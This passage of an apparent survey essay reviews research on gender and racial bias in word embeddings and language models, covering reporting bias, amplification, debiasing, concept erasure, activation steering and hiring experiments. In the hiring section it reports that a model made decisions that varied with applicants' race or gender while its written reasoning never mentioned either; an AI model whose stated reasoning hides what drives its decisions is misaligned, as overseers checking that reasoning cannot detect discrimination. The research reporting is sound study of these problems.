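However, a correlation measures only how closely the points follow a straight line, whatever its slope. It can be high even if the associations are much too weak or too strong, as two imaginary models show:

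| | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 | Job 4 | Correlation with real shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real share of women | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | |
| Model A | 47% | 49% | 51% | 53% | 1.00 |
| Model B | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.89 |

Model A barely distinguishes the jobs and Model B allows no exceptions, but both correlate with reality about as well as the GloVe vectors, or better.

The GloVe scores are not even percentages. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues accept that distances between word vectors lack an intuitive interpretation, and they needed the labour statistics to convert scores into shares of women. The converted figures are still approximate. If women's shares of the 50 jobs have a standard deviation of 30 points, a correlation of 0.90 leaves a typical error of about 13 points:

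$$30\times\sqrt{1-0.90^2}\approx 13$$

The result is also little evidence about associations that don't correspond to any fact. Labour statistics can show whether most nurses are women, but no statistic could show that the names of African Americans really are less pleasant than those of European Americans.

### What writers leave unsaid

How often people write about something is an unreliable guide to how common it is. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, call this reporting bias. In about a trillion words of web text, they found "murdered" 2.8 million times and "hugged" 610,000 times. "Won the race" appeared six times as often as "lost the race", although most races have more losers than winners.

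Their figures for traffic accidents show how large the discrepancy can be. The last column divides mentions on the web by crashes in the United States in 2006:

| | Crashes | Mentions | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The mentions include crashes in other years and countries, and probably in novels, so the last column is only a rough guide. But an aeroplane crash clearly gets thousands of times as much attention as a car crash.

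Gordon and Van Durme attribute reporting bias to two habits. People leave out what their listeners already know, so they don't usually say "the man with two legs". They also prefer to talk about what is interesting or important to them. The first habit explains why "male nurse" is more common than "female nurse".

Embeddings can partly overcome the first habit, since they still place "nurse" closer to "female". This is probably because, as Gordon and Van Durme note, people often reveal what they take for granted without meaning to. Someone who complains that both legs hurt reveals that people normally have two. Similarly, a writer who mentions that the nurse took off her gloves reveals the nurse's gender, because English makes pronouns hard to avoid.

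The second habit is harder to overcome. Suppose ten people in an ethnic group of a million each commit a violent attack. If each attack leads to 5,000 sentences on the web, and every other member inspires a tenth of a sentence on average, then a third of all sentences about the group will concern violence, although only one member in 100,000 was violent. A model could learn these proportions perfectly and still mislead anyone who took them for facts about the group. Something like this may explain GPT-3's association between Muslims and terrorism.

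### Who is missing from the text

Bender and colleagues argue that web text overrepresents people who already have power. Some people have no internet access. Others avoid sites where they expect harassment, or write on smaller sites that crawlers are less likely to reach, and filters may then remove more of what they wrote. Even modest losses add up. Suppose that a group makes up 10% of a language's speakers and that each of these four steps keeps 80% as much of its text as of everyone else's. The group's share of the corpus would be

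$$\frac{10\times0.8^4}{10\times0.8^4+90}\approx 4.4\%$$

Several findings support parts of this argument. C4's blocklist removed documents in African American English far more often than others, and men are overrepresented among Reddit's users and Wikipedia's editors. *Radar de Parité* (2023) describes a program that found a similar imbalance in 282,512 French Canadian news stories, where women were only 28.3% of the people quoted. The share ranged from 25.2% to 32.9% across six news organisations, so choosing a different one would not have fixed the problem.

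Caliskan-Islam and colleagues acknowledge that their web corpus does not represent any one population and may be disproportionately American. It therefore seems wrong to attribute the corpus's associations to English speakers in general, let alone to humanity.

Still, adding the missing writers might change a model less than expected, because people often share the common associations about their own group. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues cite earlier Implicit Association Test results in which African Americans also favoured European Americans, though less strongly than European Americans did. A more representative corpus might therefore weaken some prejudices without reversing them. It could make more difference on subjects that the current writers ignore.

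Some distortions could survive in any collection of existing text. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) describes research showing that web language associates the concept of a person more with men than with women, even though women are about half of humanity.

### Women who are always young

Age is a good test of accuracy because the census records it as a number. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Srinivasa Desikan (2025) report no systematic age difference between men and women in the American workforce. Occupations with more women do not have younger workers either. Yet women looked younger than men in nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, YouTube and other sources.

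Some of these pictures are individually accurate. Actresses on the film site IMDb were on average 6.5 years younger than actors, based on their birthdays and the dates of the photographs. The error comes from treating the people pictured as typical.

The team had no occupation-level figures that gave both age and gender, so they matched 867 occupations to census categories and compared the images with the census by industry. In sales, production and services, women were older than men in every census year examined but younger in Google's images. The comparison could miss differences within an industry, but these are unlikely to explain why the gap was reversed in all three.

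The team then tested nine language models. In GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, social categories that were more strongly associated with men also tended to be more strongly associated with old age. The correlation across 3,495 categories was 0.87, nearly as high as the one Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had found for occupations, but the workforce shows no such link between gender and age. The comparison is imperfect because many of the categories are not jobs. Still, a model can evidently rank occupations well by gender and be wrong about the age of the people in them.

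In a more direct test, the team had GPT-4o mini write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, using male and female names matched for popularity and perceived age. For the same occupation, applicants with female names were 1.6 years younger and had 0.9 years less experience. The model had also been further trained as an assistant, so the text it learned from may not be the only cause.

### How to measure amplification

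The errors so far could all come from the text. A model can also add its own error by showing an association more strongly than its training data does, which researchers call amplification. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) first demonstrated this with a program that describes who is doing what in a photograph. Women were the cooks in 67% of the cooking pictures in the training data, but in 84% of the program's descriptions of new cooking pictures, an increase of 17 percentage points. The average increase was 5 points across all activities, and 7.2 for those that were most unequal in the training data.

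A program can do this simply by trying to be right as often as possible. If a picture is too blurred to show the cook's gender, always guessing "woman" is right 67% of the time. Guessing "woman" in 67% of cases and "man" in the rest is right only 56% of the time:

$$0.67^2+0.33^2\approx 0.56$$

The more accurate strategy turns a two-thirds majority into 100%.

Text generators can exaggerate in a similar way because of a setting called temperature, which controls how often they choose less likely words. If a model gives "woman" a probability *p* and "man" a probability 1 - *p*, then at temperature *T* it writes "woman" with probability

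$$\frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T}+(1-p)^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1, this equals *p*. At 0.5, a probability of 67% becomes 80%, so the model may have learned the proportion correctly and still produce text that exaggerates it.

Zhao and colleagues reduced amplification by controlling the program's output, without retraining it. They adjusted its answers over a whole set of pictures to bring the gender ratio for each activity close to the ratio in the training data, rather than to make it equal. This cut average amplification by 40.5% for activities, and by 47.5% in a second task that involved objects, with almost no loss of accuracy.

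### Unlike captions and prompts

In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) argue that amplification can be largely an artefact of comparing the wrong things. They studied Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on captioned pictures from the LAION collection. For each occupation, they compared the percentage of women in generated images, *G*, with the percentage in training images, *T*:

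$$A=|G-50|-|T-50|$$

If women are 25% of the engineers in the training images but only 10% of those in the generated images, their share goes from 25 to 40 points below an even split, so the amplification is 15 points. The average over 62 occupations and four prompts was 12.57 points.

But the prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", never mentioned gender, while 59.5% of the training captions did. People mention gender more often when it is unexpected, which is an example of reporting bias. Captions mentioned the gender of 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones.

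Suppose 20 of 100 mechanics in the training images are women. At those rates, captions will leave gender unstated for about 6 of the women and 56 of the men, so women are only about 10% of the mechanics whose captions resemble the prompt. A generator that copies this proportion exactly will appear to have halved women's share, from 20% to 10%.

Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with captions that were more like the prompts:

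| Training captions used for comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Random captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only those that don't state a gender | 8.66 |
| Those most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions together | 4.35 |

When they used the training captions as prompts, amplification fell to 0.68 points. This understates how much the model itself adds, because many of the captions specify a man or a woman. For captions that did not specify gender, amplification was 2.05 points, which is a fairer estimate.

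This result suggests that the model itself does not cause much of the discrepancy, but users still encounter it. People often write short prompts that don't specify gender, and someone who asks for a mechanic will still see a smaller share of women than the training images contain. Whether this counts as distortion depends on whether the generator should reflect all pictures of mechanics or only those whose captions resemble the prompt.

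### Language models and their own corpora

Researchers can make the same comparison for language models only if the developer has published the training text. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, did so for two open models, OLMo 2 and Pythia, at many points during their training. They used pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". For each pair, they calculated how much more often the words appear together in the corpus than chance would predict:

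$$\operatorname{PMI}(u,v)=\log\frac{p(u,v)}{p(u)\,p(v)}$$

Here *u* is "Italy" and *v* is "lazy" or "diligent". The difference between the two values shows which version the corpus favours. Before training, this difference was unrelated to the models' preferences, but a positive correlation appeared within the first 2,000 steps and persisted. In OLMo 2, most of the bias developed in the first 7% of the original training, alongside basic language ability. This is good evidence that models learn stereotypes from their own training text, though again a correlation doesn't show whether they learn them at the right strength.

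Two models can also reflect the same corpus differently by chance. Yahia and colleagues compared ten versions of a small Pythia model, trained on the same text from different random starting points. Their overall scores on one test of stereotypes differed by at most 3.9 percentage points, but their scores on stereotypes about physical appearance differed by as much as 19.4. Some of this difference may be noise from a small number of test sentences.

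*How far can bias go?* (Thaler et al., 2024) compared the gender of people in different occupations in Dolma, an open corpus, and in the output of OLMo 7B, a model trained on it. The two correlated strongly, but women's share was lower in the output across all occupations. A lower share can strengthen or weaken a stereotype. For example, the stereotype gets stronger if women's share of engineers falls from 20% to 10%, but weaker if their share of nurses falls from 90% to 80%.

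Translation models also don't always simply copy their training data. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) reports that none of the speech translation models it examined closely followed the gender each term usually had in the training data, although the data's general male skew did influence them.

Later training can change the proportions again. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had four successive versions of OLMo 3 write 9,600 stories about people in 15 occupations, without saying whether they were men or women. The original model already made nearly all occupations more female than they are in American labour statistics. Each stage of further training increased the odds of a female character, until they were 3.14 times those of the original model. For an occupation that started at 40% women, this would mean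 about 68%:

$$\frac{0.4}{0.6}\times3.14\approx2.09,\qquad \frac{2.09}{1+2.09}\approx68\%$$

The text used in the first of these stages contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and its mentions of the occupations were mostly male. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that neither count explains the change. The occupations kept much of their order despite the change, with carpenters and mechanics still the least likely to be women. This fits Yahia and colleagues' finding that later training largely preserves stereotypes, since such training can raise women's share of every occupation without changing which ones seem most feminine.

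### Model workers and real workers

*Generating the Modal Worker* (Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison with labour statistics. It audited 1.5 million fictional workers in 41 American occupations, generated by GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every worker the same gender, while GPT-4 gave 99% of them the same gender and Gemini 89%. DeepSeek, Mistral and GPT-4 therefore behave much like Model B in the earlier table.

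In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, most of the fictional workers belonged to the gender that is a minority in the real job. In 20 of those 27, most were women. Women are 23% of American chefs, but all four models made most of their chefs women. Gemini made 85% of its software developers women, compared with 20% in the statistics. Van der Linden and colleagues suspect that efforts to make the models fairer have overcorrected.

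The racial figures were further off. On average across occupations and models, white workers were underrepresented by 31 percentage points and Black workers by 9, while Hispanic and Asian workers were overrepresented by 17 and 12. Gemini's overall racial mix was more varied than the other models', but it still made 99.9% of housekeepers Hispanic. Three of the four models also typically gave men and women the same salary, although men actually earned a median of $7,592 more in the occupations where the team could compare pay.

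The audit shows that the fictional workers these products generate are not a reliable sample of the workforce. It cannot show what uncorrected versions would have done, because it tested finished commercial products.

Image generators, by contrast, exaggerate the gender imbalance in male-dominated professions. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) found that 93.0% of the people in images of these professions were men, a higher proportion than in labour data. In images of professions with no strong stereotype, 68.3% were men.

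How closely a model reflects the world also depends on the kind of text a user requests. In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States about who usually does 22 jobs and household tasks. They put the same questions to eight models, including GPT-5.1. The five general-purpose models' answers correlated at 0.81 with those of local respondents. But when the models wrote scripts and other media about people doing these tasks, the characters were more often male than those answers would suggest. The average shift towards men was 0.72 on a scale from -2 (men) to 2 (women).

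Film and television have about three men for every woman, so the models may have reflected people's beliefs in their answers and screen conventions in their scripts. A script that accurately imitates a film would then misrepresent the workforce. For the three countries outside the United States, the shift was much smaller when the prompts were in English, so testing only in English would have missed most of it.

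The survey also shows that "the world" is not a single standard. American respondents strongly associated secretaries with women, while Indian respondents associated them with men, so one fixed vector for "secretary" cannot reflect both countries' associations.

*Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026) found a similar problem with personality. In human studies, women score higher than men on emotionality by 0.98 standard deviations in the United States, 0.47 in Japan and 0.41 in Korea. When prompted in other languages, models developed mainly for English often exaggerated the local gap by a factor of two to five. Applying the American gap everywhere would exaggerate it by a factor of 2.1 in Japan and 2.4 in Korea, which doesn't explain a factor of five.

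### What each position has to concede

Models seem to learn fairly well which associations are stronger than others, but they are much less reliable about how strong each one is. There is better evidence of distortion in finished products than in uncorrected models, where the distortion looks smaller once researchers compare like with like.

If models distort their corpora, people who would leave the models uncorrected cannot defend every association as a faithful record. People who would correct the representations gain an argument, but only for removing the exaggeration. If a model already overstates the share of chefs who are women, pushing it further towards women would add to the error. People who would control only the outputs must accept that the representations they want to preserve contain mistakes as well as information, and they need reliable outside figures to tell which is which.

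If models reflect their corpora faithfully, people who want to correct them must admit that they are removing accurate information about how people write, and argue that its harm outweighs its value. People who want to control outputs face the full bias dilemma of Deery and Bailey, because the model has no error whose correction would make its answers both fairer and more accurate. People who want to leave models alone still can't claim that a model describes the world, because web text overrepresents rare events such as plane crashes and underrepresents people who never wrote for the web.

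## Does correcting a representation remove the bias, and what does it cost?

The correction that Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed in 2016 makes "nurse" equally close to "he" and "she". But "nurse" stays close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, therefore argued that the correction mostly hides the bias. Newer methods remove more of it, but they also have drawbacks.

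### Why corrected words still cluster by gender

The correction barely changes the similarities between ordinary words. Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" have a similarity of 0.5 and each has a gender component of 0.2, which is more than twice the average that Bolukbasi and colleagues measured for occupations. Neutralizing both words changes their similarity to

$$\frac{0.5-0.2\times0.2}{1-0.2^2}\approx 0.48$$

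The two words are still neighbours, even if they became neighbours partly because writers associate both jobs with women.

Gonen and Goldberg tested how much gender information survives in this way. They used the corrected Google News vectors and GN-GloVe, a version of GloVe whose makers had trained it to store gender in a single number of each vector, which users could then delete. They took the 500 words that had leaned furthest towards each gender before the correction, leaving out words that are gendered by definition. A program then sorted the corrected vectors into two groups by similarity alone. In a second test, a classifier studied the corrected vectors of 1,000 such words and guessed which way another 4,000 had leaned. Guessing at random would be right half the time in both tests:

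| | Google News, original | Google News, corrected | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups match the original lean | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier is right about new words | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

An occupation's neighbours also still reflected its gender lean. The number of male-leaning words around an occupation correlated with the occupation's own lean at 0.747 before the correction and 0.606 afterwards. On the WEAT, women's first names were still closer to family words, and men's to career words.

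Gonen and Goldberg consider this more dangerous than the famous analogies. A program that learns from a company's past hiring decisions might learn to mark down a word that is common in women's CVs. If similar words still lie close to it, the program will mark those down too, without using "he" or "she".

However, some of this clustering would remain in any useful embedding. Before the correction, the words most strongly associated with women included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and those most strongly associated with men included "rookie", "training camp" and "knee surgery". Sports words are related in meaning whoever plays the sport, so a program can often recover a word's original gender association from its topic. The experiments prove that gender information remains after the correction, but they don't show how much of it is prejudice.

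### More than one direction

A developer could try to remove the rest by deleting more directions. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, tested this on three popular sets of word vectors, GloVe, word2vec and FastText. They looked for the directions in which paired words such as "he" and "she" differ most. The first direction accounted for about 48% of the variation, the first five for nearly 80% and the first ten for more than 93%.

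These figures suggest that most of the difference between the paired words lies in a few directions, a property called low rank. But *n* pairs can yield at most *n* directions, so ten directions will always explain nearly everything if the list of pairs is short.

Deleting the first direction reduced direct bias almost to zero, and it stayed there, as the measure's definition nearly guarantees. The WEAT score fell more slowly, and in some cases rose again as more directions were deleted. Each deletion also moved the vectors further from their original positions, and words generally lost more of their original neighbours. Kresin and colleagues conclude that no single number of deletions is best for every embedding and every measure.

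Another approach, adversarial debiasing, uses a second program that predicts each word's gender lean from its vector, and penalizes the embedding during training when those predictions are accurate. Kenna (2021), in *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings*, repeated the sorting test on vectors trained this way. The groups matched the words' original lean 66% of the time, compared with 88.9% after the 2016 correction. But Kenna trained the vectors on a single short book, Kafka's *Metamorphosis*, with 1,312 distinct words, and did not check whether they were still useful for anything else. The method also needs the original corpus, which Google has not released for its news vectors.

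### When a partial correction makes a classifier less fair

Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, tested corrected vectors in a working system. They trained a program to guess people's occupations from nearly 400,000 online biographies covering 28 occupations. For each occupation, they compared how often the program recognised the women and the men who really had it. If it recognised 80% of male surgeons and 70% of female ones, the gap would be 10 points. They also trained a separate classifier to guess each person's gender from the program's internal summary of the biography:

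| Method | Occupations guessed correctly | Average gap between women and men | Genders guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GloVe vectors | 81.8% | 9.1 points | 86% |
| Gendered words deleted from the biographies | 80.4% | 7.0 points | 68% |
| Standard correction | 80.7% | 11.9 points | 88% |
| Correction applied to all words | 81.7% | 6.9 points | 66% |

The standard correction made the program less fair. Prost and colleagues explain that it removes gender leanings from neutral words but leaves "he", "she" and other gendered words unchanged. About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and in the original vectors their small, irregular leanings partly obscure the signal from the few gendered words. Removing this noise makes the person's gender easier for the program to detect.

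When Prost and colleagues applied the correction to every word, "he" and "she" ended up with the same vector. The gap narrowed by about a quarter, and accuracy barely fell. A classifier could still guess a person's gender 66% of the time, but that is close to the lowest rate one could hope for. The counts of women and men in each occupation imply that someone who knew only a person's occupation could guess their gender 63% of the time. However, a translation program could not use these vectors, because it has to distinguish "he" from "she".

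### Erasing a concept with a guarantee

These corrections depend on somebody's list of word pairs. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, instead starts from vectors that somebody has labelled by group, such as biographies of women and men. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that erasing a concept from such vectors requires only one condition. If *X* is the vector for a biography and *Z* is the person's gender, the two groups must have the same average vector:

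$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid Z=\text{woman}]=\mathbb{E}[X\mid Z=\text{man}]$$

A linear classifier multiplies each number in a vector by a weight and adds up the results. If the two groups have the same average vector, they also get the same average score, whatever the weights are. Belrose and colleagues showed that a linear classifier then can't achieve a lower average penalty for its errors than one that ignores the vectors. This holds for all the standard penalties used to train such classifiers. They also showed that any method with this guarantee must make the averages equal. Among the linear methods that do so, LEACE changes the vectors least, and it removes only one direction for a concept with two values.

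Two groups can have the same average and still be distinguishable. Suppose each person's vector is a single number. Half the women have -1, the other half have 1, and all the men have 0. Both groups average 0, so training a linear classifier to tell them apart would achieve nothing. But a program that squares the number gets 1 for every woman and 0 for every man. Belrose and colleagues suspect that nobody can block all such nonlinear methods without damaging the vectors, unless they know in detail how the data arose. Language models are nonlinear, so the guarantee does not cover everything a model might do with an erased vector. Belrose and colleagues hope that linear erasure will often be enough, because neural networks seem to store many concepts as directions.

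On biographies encoded by BERT, LEACE reduced linear classifiers to chance at guessing gender. The typical gap between women and men in an occupation classifier fell from 19.8 points to 8.4, while the classifier's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. But refitting the occupation classifier to the erased vectors raised the gap to 15.8 points, which undid about two thirds of the improvement. This is a serious weakness for vectors that a developer plans to release, since other people will train their own classifiers on them.

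He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved a result that helps to explain why some gender information remains. Imagine that a correction has removed all average differences between women and men in the same occupation. Nurses of both genders then have the average vector $m_1$, and everyone else has the average $m_0$. If a share $\pi_w$ of the women and $\pi_m$ of the men are nurses, then

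$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid\text{woman}]-\mathbb{E}[X\mid\text{man}]=(\pi_w-\pi_m)(m_1-m_0)$$

Suppose that 40% of the women and 5% of the men are nurses. The first bracket is 0.35, so women and men can have the same average only if $m_1$ equals $m_0$, and then a linear classifier could no longer tell nurses from other people. A correction that makes women and men equal overall must either destroy the information about who is a nurse or leave a difference between female and male nurses.

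He and colleagues confirmed this on images, not text. They applied LEACE to 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, and in all four image models they tested, the erased attribute was still detectable among pictures that shared the other attribute. Their own variant of LEACE removes only the differences within each group, such as those between female and male nurses. On chest X-rays, it avoided most of the loss in diagnostic performance that LEACE caused. But the variant needs labels for occupation as well as gender, and it would leave the link between nursing and women in place. People would have to decide on moral grounds whether to keep that link.

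Erasing a concept also worsens a model's predictions if the model relies heavily on that concept. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every layer of several language models. The prediction loss of Meta's LLaMA 7B rose from 0.69 to 1.73, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. Gender is presumably less central to language than grammar, but Belrose and colleagues had not yet tested such narrow concepts.

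### Steering a large model as it runs

Researchers can edit a large language model's activations, the vectors it computes at each layer, while it runs and without changing its parameters. In steering, they add a vector to the activations to shift the model's behavior, as Li and colleagues did to make models less toxic.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested this on social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model now several generations old. The researchers had earlier identified millions of directions, called features, that become active when the model processes particular subjects. They chose 29 features related to bias and politics and turned each one up and down. They then gave the model two tests of knowledge and BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions that tests whether it relies on stereotypes.

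Moderate steering preserved the model's knowledge, but stronger steering sharply reduced it. Within the moderate range, turning up a feature for multiple perspectives and balance reduced the overall bias score by about 3%, age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%. Steering with a feature for neutrality lowered bias in all nine categories but slightly reduced accuracy.

The effects of other features were harder to predict. Turning up a feature that was active in discussions of gender bias raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion increased the number of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration increased it by only 3.9%. The subject that activates a feature evidently does not reliably predict the feature's effects. Anthropic also found in preliminary tests that ordinary prompts had similarly precise effects,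 which would make steering hard to justify for this purpose.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) also found that side effects are common. It measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. The effects were often lopsided, so that strengthening one behaviour might strengthen a second, while strengthening the second weakened the first. Similarity between the behaviours' directions explained at most 23% of the effects, but the study found another way to forecast many of them before steering, which could help a developer decide what to test.

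Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the side effects of steering in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*. Standard steering treats changes in all other directions as equally harmful. Their method gives more weight to changes in directions where the model's activations are usually large, then finds the edit with the smallest total weighted change. They report that this harms performance on unrelated tasks less than standard steering does.

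Steering has also had some success against dialect bias. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports that steering reduced the preference for standard English by 7% to 21% in six models, so most of the preference remained. Steering worked better than both prompting and a form of further training, and the models stayed about as fluent in standard English.

### Hiring decisions

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) provides the best evidence that editing activations can make a decision fairer. The researchers asked models whether to interview applicants whose CVs differed only in signs of race or gender, and told the models not to discriminate. With this simple prompt, the models showed almost no bias. But when the prompt also described a real employer, such as Meta or General Motors, or limited acceptance to the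 top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. The differences always favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men, and they persisted when the researchers removed all language about diversity from Meta's description.

To correct this, Karvonen and Marks first recorded a model's activations on a separate set of artificial examples. The difference between the averages for, say, Black and white people gave a direction *u* of length 1, after some rescaling. They then moved every activation *v* to the midpoint *b* between the two groups along that direction:

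$$v'=v-(v\cdot u-b)\,u$$

If one group averages 1 along the direction and the other averages 3, the correction sets every activation's component along that direction to 2. The researchers applied this correction for race and gender, at every layer and for every token. Setting the component to zero, as in the 2016 correction, had left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, such as that of Morehouse College, where most students are Black. Removing names from the CVs would not have helped there. The edit changed average acceptance rates by at most 1.8 points in settings that had been unbiased to begin with. The cost in general knowledge, as measured by the multiple-choice exam MMLU, varied by model:

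| Model | MMLU score before | MMLU score after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

These results are evidence against relying on output control alone. Having commercial models reason before answering removed the racial bias in one setting, but the bias returned when the prompt asked for only the top 10%. Claude 4 Sonnet reached different decisions on 63 CVs depending on the applicant's apparent race or gender, but its written reasoning never mentioned either, so a company checking that reasoning would have found no sign of discrimination. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that telling two models to ignore race and gender only partly removed their bias. In some cases the instruction turned a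 preference for a group into a preference against it.

The experiment was limited because most of the prompts had no detailed job description and the researchers could edit only models whose parameters are public. An employer that rents a commercial model would have to rely on its maker to make the edit. The models also favoured the groups that web text tends to treat worse, which fits poorly with the original argument for correction. The edit made decisions less sensitive to race and gender, whichever group the bias favoured. The results do not show that the prejudices learned from the corpus had gone, and Karvonen and Marks say that they did not set out to remove every association with a group.

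*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that models can represent people from different groups as more or less capable even when tests of their behaviour detect no difference. Steering these representations changed how often the models hired people and how technical their answers were.

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (2026) examined 29 models and 177 occupations. As in the earlier experiment, the models favoured women and Black candidates, but they penalized disabled candidates. The training that turns a model into an assistant had shifted its internal representation of disability towards lower odds of being hired, and its representations of gender and race towards higher odds. Karvonen and Marks corrected only for race and gender, so an employer who copied their edit exactly would probably leave the penalty for disability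 in place.

### When a lower bias score does not mean fairer treatment

In the hiring studies, researchers changed a model's activations and measured the same model's decisions. Many other researchers measure only associations and assume that weaker ones will lead to fairer treatment. Steed and colleagues found in 2022 that reducing bias in a model before fine-tuning may not help afterwards.

Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, question whether removing a biased association makes a system fairer, meaning that it works equally well for different groups of users. They imagine a country where northerners, easterners, southerners and westerners each use the name of one other group as an insult. Southerners, for example, say "northern" when they complain about something. A program that learns to recognise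 complaints will associate "northern" with negative feelings. If a developer removes that association, the program will miss some complaints by southerners and work no better for northerners, who never use the word. The correction would help northerners as users only if they used the word differently from everyone else. Cabello and colleagues think this is rare, except with slurs that a group has reclaimed.

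They also compared 13 real models, including versions of BERT. They measured how strongly each model associated "he" and "she" with 60 occupations, then had each model fill in missing words and checked whether its choices matched men's preferences better than women's. They found no consistent relationship between the two. RoBERTa-base was among the most biased models on one measure of association, but on one measure of fairness it treated men and women more equally than any other model did.

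This is weaker evidence than the thought experiment. The three measures of association often differed on which models were most biased, and the gap between men and women never exceeded 1.63 points on either measure of fairness, so there was little unfairness to predict. The argument also concerns the people who use a system, not the people it describes. The search engine that ranks Mary's page below John's is unfair to Mary no matter who is searching, and weakening the association could still help her.

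Hate-speech detectors can wrongly flag harmless posts by members of a minority or miss abuse aimed at them. In *Debiasing Static Embeddings for Hate Speech Detection*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2025) corrected three sets of word vectors for gender and race, using both the full and the soft version of the 2016 method. They trained detectors on two collections of tweets, one that records who wrote each tweet and another that records whom it targets.

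The correction did not reliably help the people who wrote the tweets, and most of its effects on missed abuse could have been due to chance. The exception was harmful. With the original word2vec vectors, the detector was less likely to miss abuse of women than abuse of men, and both corrections significantly weakened this advantage. This effect may also be due to chance, because such a result would occur by chance about 4% of the time and the team made 18 such comparisons.

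Lower stereotype scores for the vectors did, however, correlate with fewer missed insults against Black and Asian people, relative to white people. Soft correction also made some insults easier to detect. It raised the detector's score for "Well that's ok-you're a girl" from 0.16 to 0.69, which counts against the worry that correction always makes subtle prejudice harder to recognise. But it also raised the score for a joke wishing people a happy Chinese New Year and a "traffic free drive to work" from 0.10 to 0.62, and a detector would have little basis for flagging that joke without information about the stereotype of Asian drivers. Sun and colleagues picked these examples because their scores had changed the most, so the examples are not typical.

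### When people should be treated differently

Most tests of bias reward a model for treating every group the same. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 such tests and found that a model that ignored all differences between groups would do well on 32. But ignoring differences is sometimes a mistake. For example, American law lets a synagogue prefer Jewish applicants when it hires a director to plan its policies. A shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap.

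Wang and colleagues therefore wrote eight sets of 2,000 questions. Four sets ask about facts, such as law, religion and employment. The other four require a value judgement, such as which of two stereotypes would do more harm. In each set, the correct answer distinguishes between two groups in half of the questions and treats them alike in the other half. If a model picks the correct group *A* times, the wrong group *B* times and "no difference" *C* times in the first half, and wrongly picks a group *F* times in the second half, its two scores are

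$$\text{difference awareness}=\frac{A}{A+B+C},\qquad \text{contextual awareness}=\frac{A}{A+F}$$

A model that always answers "no difference" scores 0 on difference awareness. A model that always picks a group, and picks the right one whenever the groups differ, scores 1 on difference awareness but only 0.5 on contextual awareness.

The team tested ten models from 2024. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on established fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness, so making models more capable may not be enough to solve the problem.

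Wang and colleagues then added instructions to be unbiased, taken from earlier research, to the prompts of three of the larger models. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case, especially on questions of value. Some models also lost correct answers about facts. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation might now say that neither gender was. Instructions to pay more attention to differences had the opposite effect, causing models to report differences where there were none.

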